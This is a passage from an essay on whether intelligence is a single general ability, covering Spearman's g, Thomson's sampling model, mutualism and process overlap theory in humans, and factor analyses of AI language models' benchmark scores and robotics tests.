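Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every way of thinking that suits its niche counts as intelligent, then almost every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another. A pluralist would have to use something other than intelligence to explain why only humans have economies, as Vinding tries to do by appealing to tools.

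### Degrees of generality

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence but still compare how general different systems are. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Humans are limited too, since almost any human plan would quickly fail in the deep sea, the Earth's crust or the centre of a star. The deep sea is a less clear example, because humans have visited it in submersibles, and how general they look depends on whether we count what they can build. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric.

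That concession still lets us speak usefully of degrees of generality. A mind can be imperfectly general without being specialised, just as a country can be imperfectly democratic without being a dictatorship. We can call one mind more general than another if it comes out ahead under every reasonable weighting, and leave the two unranked if the order depends on which reasonable weighting we use. By this test, Einstein ranks above the toddler, but we can't rank him against Beethoven.

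Such a ranking is more secure the further the weights would have to shift to overturn it. Suppose humans score 50 points higher than chimpanzees on 95 of 100 tasks and 50 points lower on the other five, which might include some tests of working memory. Chimpanzees lead overall only if each of those five tasks counts more than 19 times as much as each of the others. A critic could choose such weights but would have to justify them. The list of tasks may still reflect human blind spots.

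A ranking of minds by intelligence doesn't support claims about *how much* more intelligent one is than another. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites predictions of machines two or three orders of magnitude above the human level, and a claim that artificial agents have already become thirty-three million times more intelligent in fifty years. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but asks what it would mean for such a figure to be true. Even on Legg and Hutter's scale, where no score exceeds 1, an agent with 0.8 is not obviously twice as intelligent as one with 0.4.

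### When the weights matter

In Economics from the Top Down, Fix gives a more quantitative reason for doubt, comparing chess players by the speed of the computers that beat them. In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lost to a program that examined about 16,000 positions a second. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second to beat Kasparov, so by this measure Kasparov was more than 10,000 times better at chess than Dreyfus. Nobody thinks he was 10,000 times more intelligent, and Fix suggests that his lead would shrink as we added other tasks to the comparison.

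Fix simulated this with up to 10,000 tasks on which people's abilities were unrelated, and the differences between people's averages almost disappeared. If the tasks are uncorrelated and people vary equally on each, the standard deviation of people's averages, which measures how widely those averages differ, falls with the square root of the number of tasks. With 10,000 tasks, it is a hundredth of what it is with one. But if every pair of tasks correlates at 0.25, it never falls below half of what it is with one task.

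Fix calls the assumption of unrelated abilities unrealistic and then uses a model in which each task correlates at 0.99 with the next. If nothing else connects the tasks, tasks 100 steps apart correlate at 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and tasks 500 steps apart at less than 0.01. Averaging over thousands of tasks would still make people look much alike. So the conclusion depends on whether people who are good at one thing tend to be good at very different things, which we can't learn from Fix's models. A small spread among people also wouldn't reduce the distance between people and chimpanzees.

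Correlations also determine how much harm a disputed choice of weights can do. Suppose two examiners each draw up a set of *n* tests with no test in common, and every pair of tests correlates at *r*. People's totals on the two sets then correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each examiner uses ten tests and the correlation between any two tests, *r*, is zero, their totals are unrelated and they will disagree about who is more able. If *r* is 0.3, the totals correlate at 0.81, and with fifty tests each they correlate at 0.96. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that someone can always devise a rival formula, but a reasonable one will give very different results only if abilities are weakly related. They doubt that abilities are strongly related, and point out that sight and grasping with five fingers have no obvious connection to solving verbal puzzles. Data on people can settle how strongly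 abilities are related in people, but not how people compare with an ant or a machine, whose strengths may lie in quite different places.

### Weighting tasks by what people value

People could also weight each task by how much it matters to them. The fruit fly would then lose its advantage, because people don't value the tasks it does better. "General" would also mean roughly what it means in conversation, where a generally capable person can do most of what others might ask.

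The drawback is that general ability becomes relative to whoever does the valuing. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and a dolphin would presumably give echolocation far more weight than spelling. People disagree too, since a community of hunters needs trackers more than accountants. If "more intelligent" means "better at what we want", it comes close to Hanson's betterness, which nobody expects to have a single cause.

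A measure of ability that depends on how we weight different tasks can still be objective once we fix the weights. A car's fuel consumption depends on the mix of town and motorway driving, but someone who drives mostly in town can find out which of two cars will use less. Similarly, we can ask which species is best at the tasks involved in building cars, proving theorems and trading, without claiming that those tasks should matter to dolphins.

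This makes the comparison meaningful, but a high score can't explain why humans have economies if they get the score for having them. To avoid circular reasoning, we have to measure ability on something else, such as how fast someone learns an unfamiliar puzzle, and see whether that predicts success at building and trading.

The weights matter less when the question is about causes. If better nutrition in childhood improved memory, arithmetic and music together and harmed nothing, the total would rise under every weighting. The weights affect whether the total rises only if some abilities improve while others get worse.

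## What the common factor in human test scores shows

Someone who scores above average on a vocabulary test will probably also score above average on a test of mentally rotating shapes, though the two seem to have little in common. Scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) write that it may be the most replicated result in psychology. Psychologists still disagree about what causes it.

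### Spearman's schoolchildren

The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He tested how finely children at a village school in Berkshire could tell apart tones, shades and weights, and compared the results with ratings of their intelligence. To rate their common sense outside school, he asked the two oldest children to rank their classmates, seeing them one after the other so that they couldn't confer.

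His best data came from a preparatory school that trained boys mainly for Harrow. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, he had their ranks in music and four groups of school subjects, adjusted the school ranks for age, and tested their sense of pitch himself. These are the correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
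| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. With one exception, the correlations get smaller from left to right and from top to bottom, so classics best predicts the other scores and music predicts them worst. Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities depend on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which left open whether there was one function or several. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought of this common function as "mental energy".

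Each figure is uncertain because the study tested only 22 boys. The true correlation between French and English, for example, could have been anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.85. Spearman also claimed that the common function accounted for nine tenths of success at telling tones apart. That now looks too high, because Kovacs and Conway report that very simple mental tasks rarely correlate with IQ above 0.30, and a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation. But the positive manifold itself has appeared in hundreds of later studies.

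### The one-factor model

Spearman explained the correlations with the simplest common-factor model:

score = loading × *g* + specific part

A test's loading is its weight on *g*, and the specific parts of the tests are unrelated to *g* and to one another. If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their correlations are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A psychologist sees only the correlations and calculates the loadings from them. For example, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is the first test's loading of 0.8. Squaring the three loadings shows that *g* accounts for 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the variation in the tests, or about half on average.

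We need at least four tests to check the model, because some set of loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split we multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. If the model is right, all three results should equal the product of the four loadings. Spearman's four school subjects give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close for a sample of 22 boys.

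A single common factor, *g*, cannot explain all the correlations in larger sets of tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than *g* alone would produce, and so do different spatial tests. Spearman had noticed something similar, since two exercises in Latin shared something that two in French did not. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed several separate abilities instead of *g*, but those abilities turned out to correlate too. Psychologists now usually put *g* at the top of a hierarchy, above verbal, spatial and other broad abilities. Kovacs and Conway cite estimates that *g* accounts for 40 or 50 per cent of the variation in scores on a diverse set of tests.

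The correlation of 0.67 between French and English means that boys' English scores predict about 45 per cent of the variation in their French scores (0.67²), not 67 per cent, as one popular account claims. Spearman gave the rule for squaring in a footnote. Guessing French scores from English ones produces errors only about a quarter smaller than guessing the average every time.

### Independent modules can produce the same pattern

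The imaginary brain with ten independent modules had a common factor but no general ability behind it. Godfrey Thomson made this argument in 1916, using tests that draw on modules at random. Suppose there are 100 independent modules and each test adds up a random 50 of them. Any module in one test has an even chance of being in another, so two tests share about 25 modules. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the number each uses, 25/50, or 0.5. Because the draws are random, the correlation will vary, but most pairs will fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance that ten such tests all use a particular module is 1 in 1,024, so probably no module is common to all ten. Factor analysis, the technique that extracts common factors from correlations, will still find a strong *g*.

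The module model can produce exactly the same correlations as Spearman's model. If three tests draw on 64, 49 and 36 of 100 modules, their average overlaps produce correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Spearman's model gives the same correlations when the tests' loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that no statistical method can tell the two models apart.

Hanson made the same argument as Thomson when he remarked that tasks using many modules would produce a *g* even if the modules varied independently. Baumann relied on this argument when he granted that a single measure of intelligence works for humans but attributed this to "a collection of modules that happen to correlate". Hanson returned to the idea in his book *The Age of Em*. According to Muehlhauser's summary, he cites brain structure and task performance there as evidence that many modules contribute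 to each task.

The argument is sound, but it requires a lot of overlap. If each test used only 10 of the 100 modules, two tests would share about one and correlate at 0.1. To correlate at 0.5, each has to use half of everything that varies. Any two tasks then have half their machinery in common, so the brain doesn't have a separate tool for each job. This is close to the idea of shared subproblems behind the argument from chimpanzees. But no single module has a large effect. Improving one by one standard deviation raises the tests that use it by 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations, and does nothing for the rest.

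### Shalizi's attack and the replies

Cosma Shalizi's *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) uses Thomson's model to argue against inferring causes from factor analysis. Shalizi, a statistician, simulated 1,000 people taking 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variation, and the data passed a standard check for having only one factor. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new draws, the factor accounted for 29 per cent on average.

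Shalizi adds that whenever all the correlations are positive, it follows mathematically that there is a general factor with a positive loading on every test. When he used a computer to generate random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, one factor accounted on average for 47 per cent of the variation. So the 40 or 50 per cent found in real tests is not, by itself, evidence of a common cause. He also analysed ten attributes of car models, including price, weight and engine size. The main factor was roughly the size of the car, which is a useful summary of the attributes but not the cause of a large engine.

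His more disputed claim is that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, so the positive manifold is partly their own work. The blogger Dalliard, in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, replies that if this were so, a designer who ignored *g* and tried to measure several independent abilities should find many correlations at or below zero. Thurstone expected to find independent abilities and didn't. Kovacs and Conway reject the idea of a general ability but agree with its defenders here, because tests of working memory never had to correlate with one another to count as valid and still show a positive manifold. And nobody chose Latin and mathematics as school subjects because marks in them correlated. The claim about test design therefore looks wrong, but the argument about causes doesn't depend on it.

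Defenders of *g* also object to the idea that it is an arbitrary total. Riot IQ (2025), a page by a company that sells an IQ test, cites Linda Gottfredson's complaint about people who treat intelligence as a "marble collection". It also quotes Arthur Jensen, who called *g* "a distillate" of what all the tests have in common, rather than a mixture or average. They are right that factor analysis plays down whatever is peculiar to one test. But the common factor in Thomson's ten tests would still be a weighted sum of modules, with the most weight on those that the most tests use.

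Jensen was less committed to a general mental faculty than his critics sometimes suppose. Kovacs and Conway quote him as denying that *g* is a mental process, because we could discover a process by watching one person but can find a factor only by comparing many people. He suspected that *g* reflects some property that affects every part of the brain, such as the speed of mental operations.

Shalizi also concedes that his argument doesn't rule out a single general capacity. He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which is no evidence that it is noon but doesn't prove that it isn't. He admits, too, that real intelligence tests fail a check for a single factor that the tests he simulated with Thomson's model passed. We need evidence other than the correlations to choose between explanations.

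### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different source of correlation, which they called mutualism. On this account, a child's abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. A child who reads well, for instance, can learn more arithmetic from a book.

Take a simple version with two abilities. Each one settles at a level equal to the child's own potential for it plus a fraction *m* of the other ability. If the two potentials are unrelated and vary equally, the abilities end up correlating at

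2*m* / (1 + *m*²)

When *m* is 0.25, so that four points in either reading or arithmetic add one point to the other, the correlation between them is 0.47. Nothing in the child's brain corresponds to *g*, and the two abilities need not share any mechanisms.

Mutualism predicts that correlations between abilities will build up during childhood and that improving one ability will improve others. Kovacs and Conway find such wide transfer implausible. They also argue that, under mutualism, the simplest mental tasks should correlate with one another in adults, but these tasks tend to correlate with *g* and not with each other. They think mutualism is better at explaining why closely related skills, such as vocabulary and reading, cluster. Research on whether the positive manifold changes with age might have settled the matter, but it has been inconclusive.

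### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway explain the common factor by proposing that most tests use some of the same executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, shutting out distractions and switching from one rule to another. No single executive process has to be used in every test. Each test also uses processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones.

In Thomson's model, a strong module makes up for a weak one. In process overlap theory, strengths can make up for weaknesses within a domain but not across domains, so the executive processes are a bottleneck:

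chance of a right answer = chance of meeting the executive demands × chance of meeting the verbal demands

Suppose one person can handle the verbal part of a question 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. If both meet the question's executive demands 95 per cent of the time, they answer correctly 86 and 57 per cent of the time, a gap of 29 points. If both meet those demands only 30 per cent of the time, they answer correctly 27 and 18 per cent of the time, a gap of 9 points. Specific talents therefore make less difference among people with weak executive processes, so their scores on different tests should correlate more strongly. Many studies have found that *g* does account for more of the variation among people with low scores than among people with high ones. This would be surprising if *g* were a constant ingredient of every mind.

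The theory also explains why people's worst performance is more closely related to *g* than their best. In one study, *g* correlated almost twice as strongly with people's slowest reaction times as with their fastest, presumably because the slow ones come from lapses of attention. John Duncan and colleagues found a more striking lapse when they showed people two streams of letters and digits. People had to read aloud the letters in one stream until a sign told them which stream to watch for the rest of the trial. Some ignored the sign, though they could repeat the instruction correctly before and after the task. Nearly everyone who scored below 85 on a reasoning test did this, but hardly anyone who scored above 100 did. When the experimenters pointed out the error after each trial, the same people performed normally.

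In *Attention control and process overlap theory*, Burgoyne et al. (2022) compared process overlap theory with a rival that stresses attention. They report that attention control had the highest loading on *g* of any ability they measured, and that it largely explained the correlations among the others. This supports the idea of a bottleneck, but makes the bottleneck look more like a single capacity than Kovacs and Conway suggest. However, Kovacs and Conway had already cited evidence that different tests of executive control often correlate only weakly with one another.

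Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities, not a measure of a general one. Their simulations support part of this conclusion. In a conference paper, they generated scores from their theory, without any general ability, and a standard model with *g* at the top still fitted them. But defenders of *g* have claimed that the theory supports their own view, as Gottfredson does in her response, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). *Getting Spearman off the skyhook* (2016), a reply from the University of Edinburgh, suggests that *g* might be an index biologically, summing many properties of the brain, and still be a single trait psychologically.

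Much of this dispute is about what should be called "general intelligence". If a few executive processes limit performance on most tests, improving those processes would improve performance on most tests. They would then be a common cause with several parts, whether or not they are called *g*.

### Brains, genes and training

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when something changes a brain.

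| Explanation | Damage to one part of the brain | Training one ability |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Damage to its seat harms every test | Helps everything if it reaches the general ability |
| Sampling of modules | Slight harm to many tests | Slight gains wherever tests share modules |
| Mutualism | Specific harm in adults | Gains spread, especially in childhood |
| Process overlap | Wide harm from executive areas, specific harm elsewhere | Wide gains only if executive processes improve |

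Brain damage can harm verbal abilities and spare spatial ones, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway take this as strong evidence against a general ability. It is certainly hard to reconcile with Thomson's model, in which modules are scattered across the brain, but it is compatible with Spearman's, in which every test has a specific part that damage could destroy. Better evidence comes from a study that related the place of an injury to the loss of reasoning ability. Damage that would lower IQ by one point elsewhere lowered it by 6.5 points in certain frontal and parietal regions, and each of these regions contributed separately. Process overlap theory predicts this pattern.

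Damage to the frontal lobes often leaves vocabulary and general knowledge intact, which Kovacs and Conway also count as evidence against a general ability. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people acquired this knowledge before the injury, and an ability that helps someone acquire knowledge need not be what stores it.

Scans of healthy people give similar results. Duncan and colleagues found that tasks closely related to *g* engaged specific parts of the frontal lobe, which Science News' *Looking for the brain's g force* reports as support for Spearman. Kovacs and Conway object that the study tested reasoning with unfamiliar problems, which correlates almost perfectly with *g* but isn't the same thing. When researchers have looked for brain regions associated with *g* itself, the regions they found have depended on which tests they used. Jensen's idea of a property that affects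 the whole brain has some support, because the condition of the brain's long-distance wiring predicts *g*, but that condition accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in *g*.

Even skills that might seem to have their own modules correlate with *g*. People solve a logic puzzle more easily when it concerns cheating on a social bargain or taking a precaution than when it concerns an arbitrary rule, and some evolutionary psychologists attribute this to specialised modules. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 such puzzles. The usual advantage appeared, but people who were good at one kind of puzzle tended to be good at all of them, and their accuracy correlated with *g*. Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* notes that two founders of the modular view, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, also allowed for an "improvisational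 intelligence" for problems that no module fits.

Genetic evidence is less useful for choosing between the explanations. Relatives resemble one another in *g*, but Shalizi shows that they would under Thomson's model too. If genes account for half the variation in each of thousands of independent abilities, they will account for about half the variation in any weighted sum of those abilities. Height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so adding them together gives a heritable but meaningless number. Alternatively, the same genes may affect many abilities at once. A commenter in *Factors of mental and physical abilities* suggests that *g* could be like temperature, which is a single quantity with uniform effects even though the things that raise it, such as sunlight, friction and chemical reactions, have nothing in common.

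Training would be the most direct test, but according to Arslan's group, studies of people had not established that it improves abilities very different from those trained. Kovacs and Conway cite findings that once people can do a simple task automatically, their performance on it correlates less with their reasoning scores, as we would expect if, with practice, the task no longer requires executive control.

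Average scores on some tests of abstract reasoning have risen by as much as 15 points in a generation, while scores in vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If the gain had come from a rise in one general ability, a test with a loading of 0.7 on that ability should have gained about 0.7 × 15, or 10 points, in the same generation. Whatever caused the gains improved some abilities far more than others, and some defenders of *g* accept that the gains had little to do with it.

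### A capacity that everyone shares

Intelligence tests often include a grid of coloured shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out which shape completes the pattern. Kovacs and Conway point out that some of these puzzles can't be solved reliably without colour vision. Yet among people with normal sight, small differences in colour vision don't explain who scores well. If psychologists gave the test to people with varying degrees of colour blindness, colour vision would affect the scores a great deal.

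Factor analysis also could not detect a capacity that all healthy humans have to the same degree, just as it could not detect wings in a study of healthy pigeons. *g* exists only where people differ. In Kovacs and Conway's example, the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no *g*. A population with identical brains could build cars and prove theorems, but their test scores would show no common factor except what their different upbringings produced. Conversely, mice have something like a common factor but do not develop advanced technology.

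The positive manifold still shows that "intelligence" is more than a label when applied to differences between people, because scores on unlike tests are correlated. The evidence on attention and goals also suggests that executive processes might matter to differences between species as well as between people. If these processes limit what people can do on most tests, an animal with much weaker ones might fail at nearly everything humans find easy. But chimpanzees reportedly beat humans on some tests of working memory, which relies heavily on executive processes. To find out whether executive control separates the two species, researchers would have to test both on it, because more human test scores cannot show this.

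## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Psychologists mostly have to work from correlations, which one general ability and many overlapping modules explain equally well, because they can't add neurons to a child's brain or raise the same child twice on different books. AI developers can make such changes. They can train two systems that differ only in size, or train two copies of one system on different material, and then test both on many subjects. The abilities have a common cause if one change improves them all, but if each ability needs separate work, they rise together only because developers did all of that work.

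Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best AI systems for studying whether abilities rise together, because thousands of them exist and many have been tested on the same problems. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers test the models on benchmarks, standard sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and law. To look for a common factor, they treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

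### Factors in benchmark scores

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The study concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic", because three factors fitted the scores best: comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction. But comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in the hierarchy psychologists use for human abilities. The three-factor model also fitted poorly by the usual standards, as one would expect with only 29 models.

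Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The scores did not divide into the separate factors they had expected for reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation on 12 tests, compared with 40 or 50 per cent in people. Part of the difference comes from better measurement, since a model doesn't get tired and the median test had 300 questions. The average correlation was 0.73 on all the tests but 0.63 on the six shortest. None of the tests covered spatial ability, which probably also raised the general factor's share.

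In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues summarised language models' scores using principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible. Three components captured about 97 per cent of the variation. Kearns reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) that the first alone captured about 80 per cent.

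More recent work has found factors at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers the most models of these studies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the factor over time, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) applies the method to creativity.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
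| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% for one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for one component |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% for one factor |

One factor doesn't always explain the whole pattern. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variation, but two more also explain more than would be expected from random data.

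The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. If the models had a separate skill for each category, the correlation between categories should be far lower than the correlation within them.

These correlations persuaded Epoch AI to combine 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In the published index, each benchmark has a logistic curve that converts a model's capability into an expected score:

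expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(capability − difficulty)))

Here *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it 88 per cent. The index can rank models, but its units depend partly on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100.

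### Size, data and release dates

Models tend to do better at nearly everything when they are larger and trained on more text, as newer models usually are. A sample of models from 2019 to 2025 will therefore show high correlations between almost any two benchmarks, as Epoch AI warns. Similarly, shoe size would correlate strongly with skill at algebra in a sample of people aged 2 to 20.

Krakauer checked how much of the factor comes from release dates by subtracting each benchmark's upward trend from the scores. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. So models that scored above the trend on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

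Kearns did the same for size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. When Kearns's statistical model includes size as a variable, one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variation is replaced by three with 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But a version that rescaled the scores in the same way and left size out gave almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor. The remaining correlation of 0.48 also shows that the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation, though parameter counts don't reflect differences in the amount of training text.

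Even if the factor did reflect size, it could still be real, because size might improve many of a language model's abilities at once. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which the developers of the language model PaLM 2 trained it in four sizes, from 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters, and gave each version 27 tests. Performance rose with size, though not in a straight line on every test. This is better evidence of a common cause than any factor analysis, because the developers changed the supposed cause directly.

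However, a network's size affects some tasks more than others. In Kearns's data, size predicts 52 per cent of the variation in performance on a task about jokes made by altering names, but only 12 per cent on a puzzle about who is lying. A larger network might also simply have room for more separate skills, as a larger brain might improve many separate abilities in an animal.

Gains from adding training text are harder to interpret than gains from adding parameters. A larger collection contains more chess, more law and more chemistry, so a model could improve at all three even if nothing it learned from one helped with another. "More data" would then be a label for thousands of small causes. To find out whether learning one subject helps with others, developers have to change what the text contains while keeping its amount the same.

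### A factor that may be weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked and then began to split. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four released after that. The last group includes OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem in steps before answering. According to Krakauer, these models excel more at tasks that depend on deep search, such as competition mathematics, than at recalling facts.

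Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Correlations also fall when models approach full marks on old benchmarks, because their scores can then differ only slightly.

Krakauer also removed the first component from all 19 models' scores and found an average correlation of −0.24 among the remainders. When five tests have nearly equal weights in a component, removing it leaves five remainders that must add up to about zero for every model, so their average correlation must be about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The negative average is therefore not, by itself, evidence of trade-offs between skills. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated at 0.59 with doctorate-level science questions, and school arithmetic at 0.53 with programming. That suggests two narrower abilities beneath the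 general factor, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out procedures.

### Deep or contingent

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* asked why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the data behind the index, the first component accounts for about half the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Models that score high on the second component tend to be good at operating computers but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern puzzled the essay's author, but a colleague recognised it as characteristic of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude.

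The essay describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

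The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, so the essay gives more weight to how developers spend their money. They pay heavily for training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if training in one subject improved all the others equally. However, they might still buy it if the training carried over fairly well but not completely.

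Abilities could also be partly linked, which is easy to overlook when the only options considered are a single shared capacity and entirely separate skills. If gaining four points in mathematics brought one extra point in law, the two abilities would be neither independent nor identical, and developers would have good reason to work on both.

The essay proposes testing models on something unusual that nobody trained them for, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders would struggle to do this because they don't know what the models saw in training. Creativity is one possible candidate. *AGC-Bench* finds one factor among six kinds of creative task, but this doesn't by itself show that creativity rises with other abilities.

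### The bitter lesson

Alexander defends the idea of general intelligence with a different kind of evidence, the history of how people built AI systems. For years, he writes in Astral Codex Ten, respectable opinion held that AI would need slow, expert work on each problem, with linguists writing rules for language and neuroscientists designing algorithms for robot vision. OpenAI instead trained a very large network on a very large amount of text and got a system that used language almost perfectly.

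The Bitter Lesson, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls it, is that general methods with more computing power and data keep beating clever attempts to program understanding into a machine. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of language processing, joked that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Alexander thinks brains work for a similar reason. In his view, they are networks arranged to learn whatever they need, and those that are bigger, better arranged and more experienced learn more.

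This history is a serious problem for any version of the bundle view in which each domain needs its own machinery, designed in advance, because GPT-4's developers did not have to design separate parts for law and chemistry.

The history shows that one method of learning works in many domains, but it doesn't show whether that method produces one ability or thousands. Versions of AlphaGo's algorithm learned both Go and chess, but a system did not learn chess by learning Go. Similarly, a language model could contain a great many modules that it learned from text. Hanson's picture of the brain would then be roughly right about the finished model, though wrong about how to build one.

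The training text matters too. Alexander describes writing as a way for humans to record "training data" for one another, and language models learn from what millions of people have written since. Much of the models' breadth may therefore come from cumulative culture, which a network of the same size could not have invented by itself.

### What changes when developers train for one thing

Some models are given instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests and answer questions. Burnell and colleagues' sample included GPT-3 in four sizes, with and without this training, along with models from other companies. Tuned models did better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on next-word prediction (−0.50). The difference in comprehension was too small to distinguish from zero. Instruction tuning seems to have moved two abilities in opposite directions, which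 would be impossible if both depended on a single quantity. Next-word prediction is an unusual ability, though, because models practise it in their original training and few users want it for its own sake.

A more surprising case came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company advertised the model's skill at operating computers and making three-dimensional designs. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Other people got it to slice cucumbers and drive a car around a car park. For a time, Astra ranked above specialised robot models on the RoboDojo benchmark.

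The demonstrations don't show where Astra's skill at robotics came from. It may have carried over from training on computers and design, as we would expect in the deep world. But OpenAI may also have trained Astra on robot data, in which case the skill is another example of developers doing separate work.

Neither case changes one thing at a time. A cleaner experiment would start with copies of one model, train some on mathematics and others on an equal amount of unrelated material, and test all of them on subjects such as law and translation. If the copies trained on mathematics improved more in law than the others, that would show that the two subjects share something. This might not be a single mechanism, since the model could have picked up a few widely useful habits, such as checking each step or keeping track of the question. Those habits would resemble the executive processes that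 Kovacs and Conway think limit people's scores on most tests.

### Broad but uneven

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well nine language models could control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models practiced each of ten tasks five times and were then tested in rooms with different layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. It earned full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor belt. All nine models steered the robot around a warehouse perfectly.

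But none of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. The main difficulty was grasping. Whenever a model managed to move a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms.

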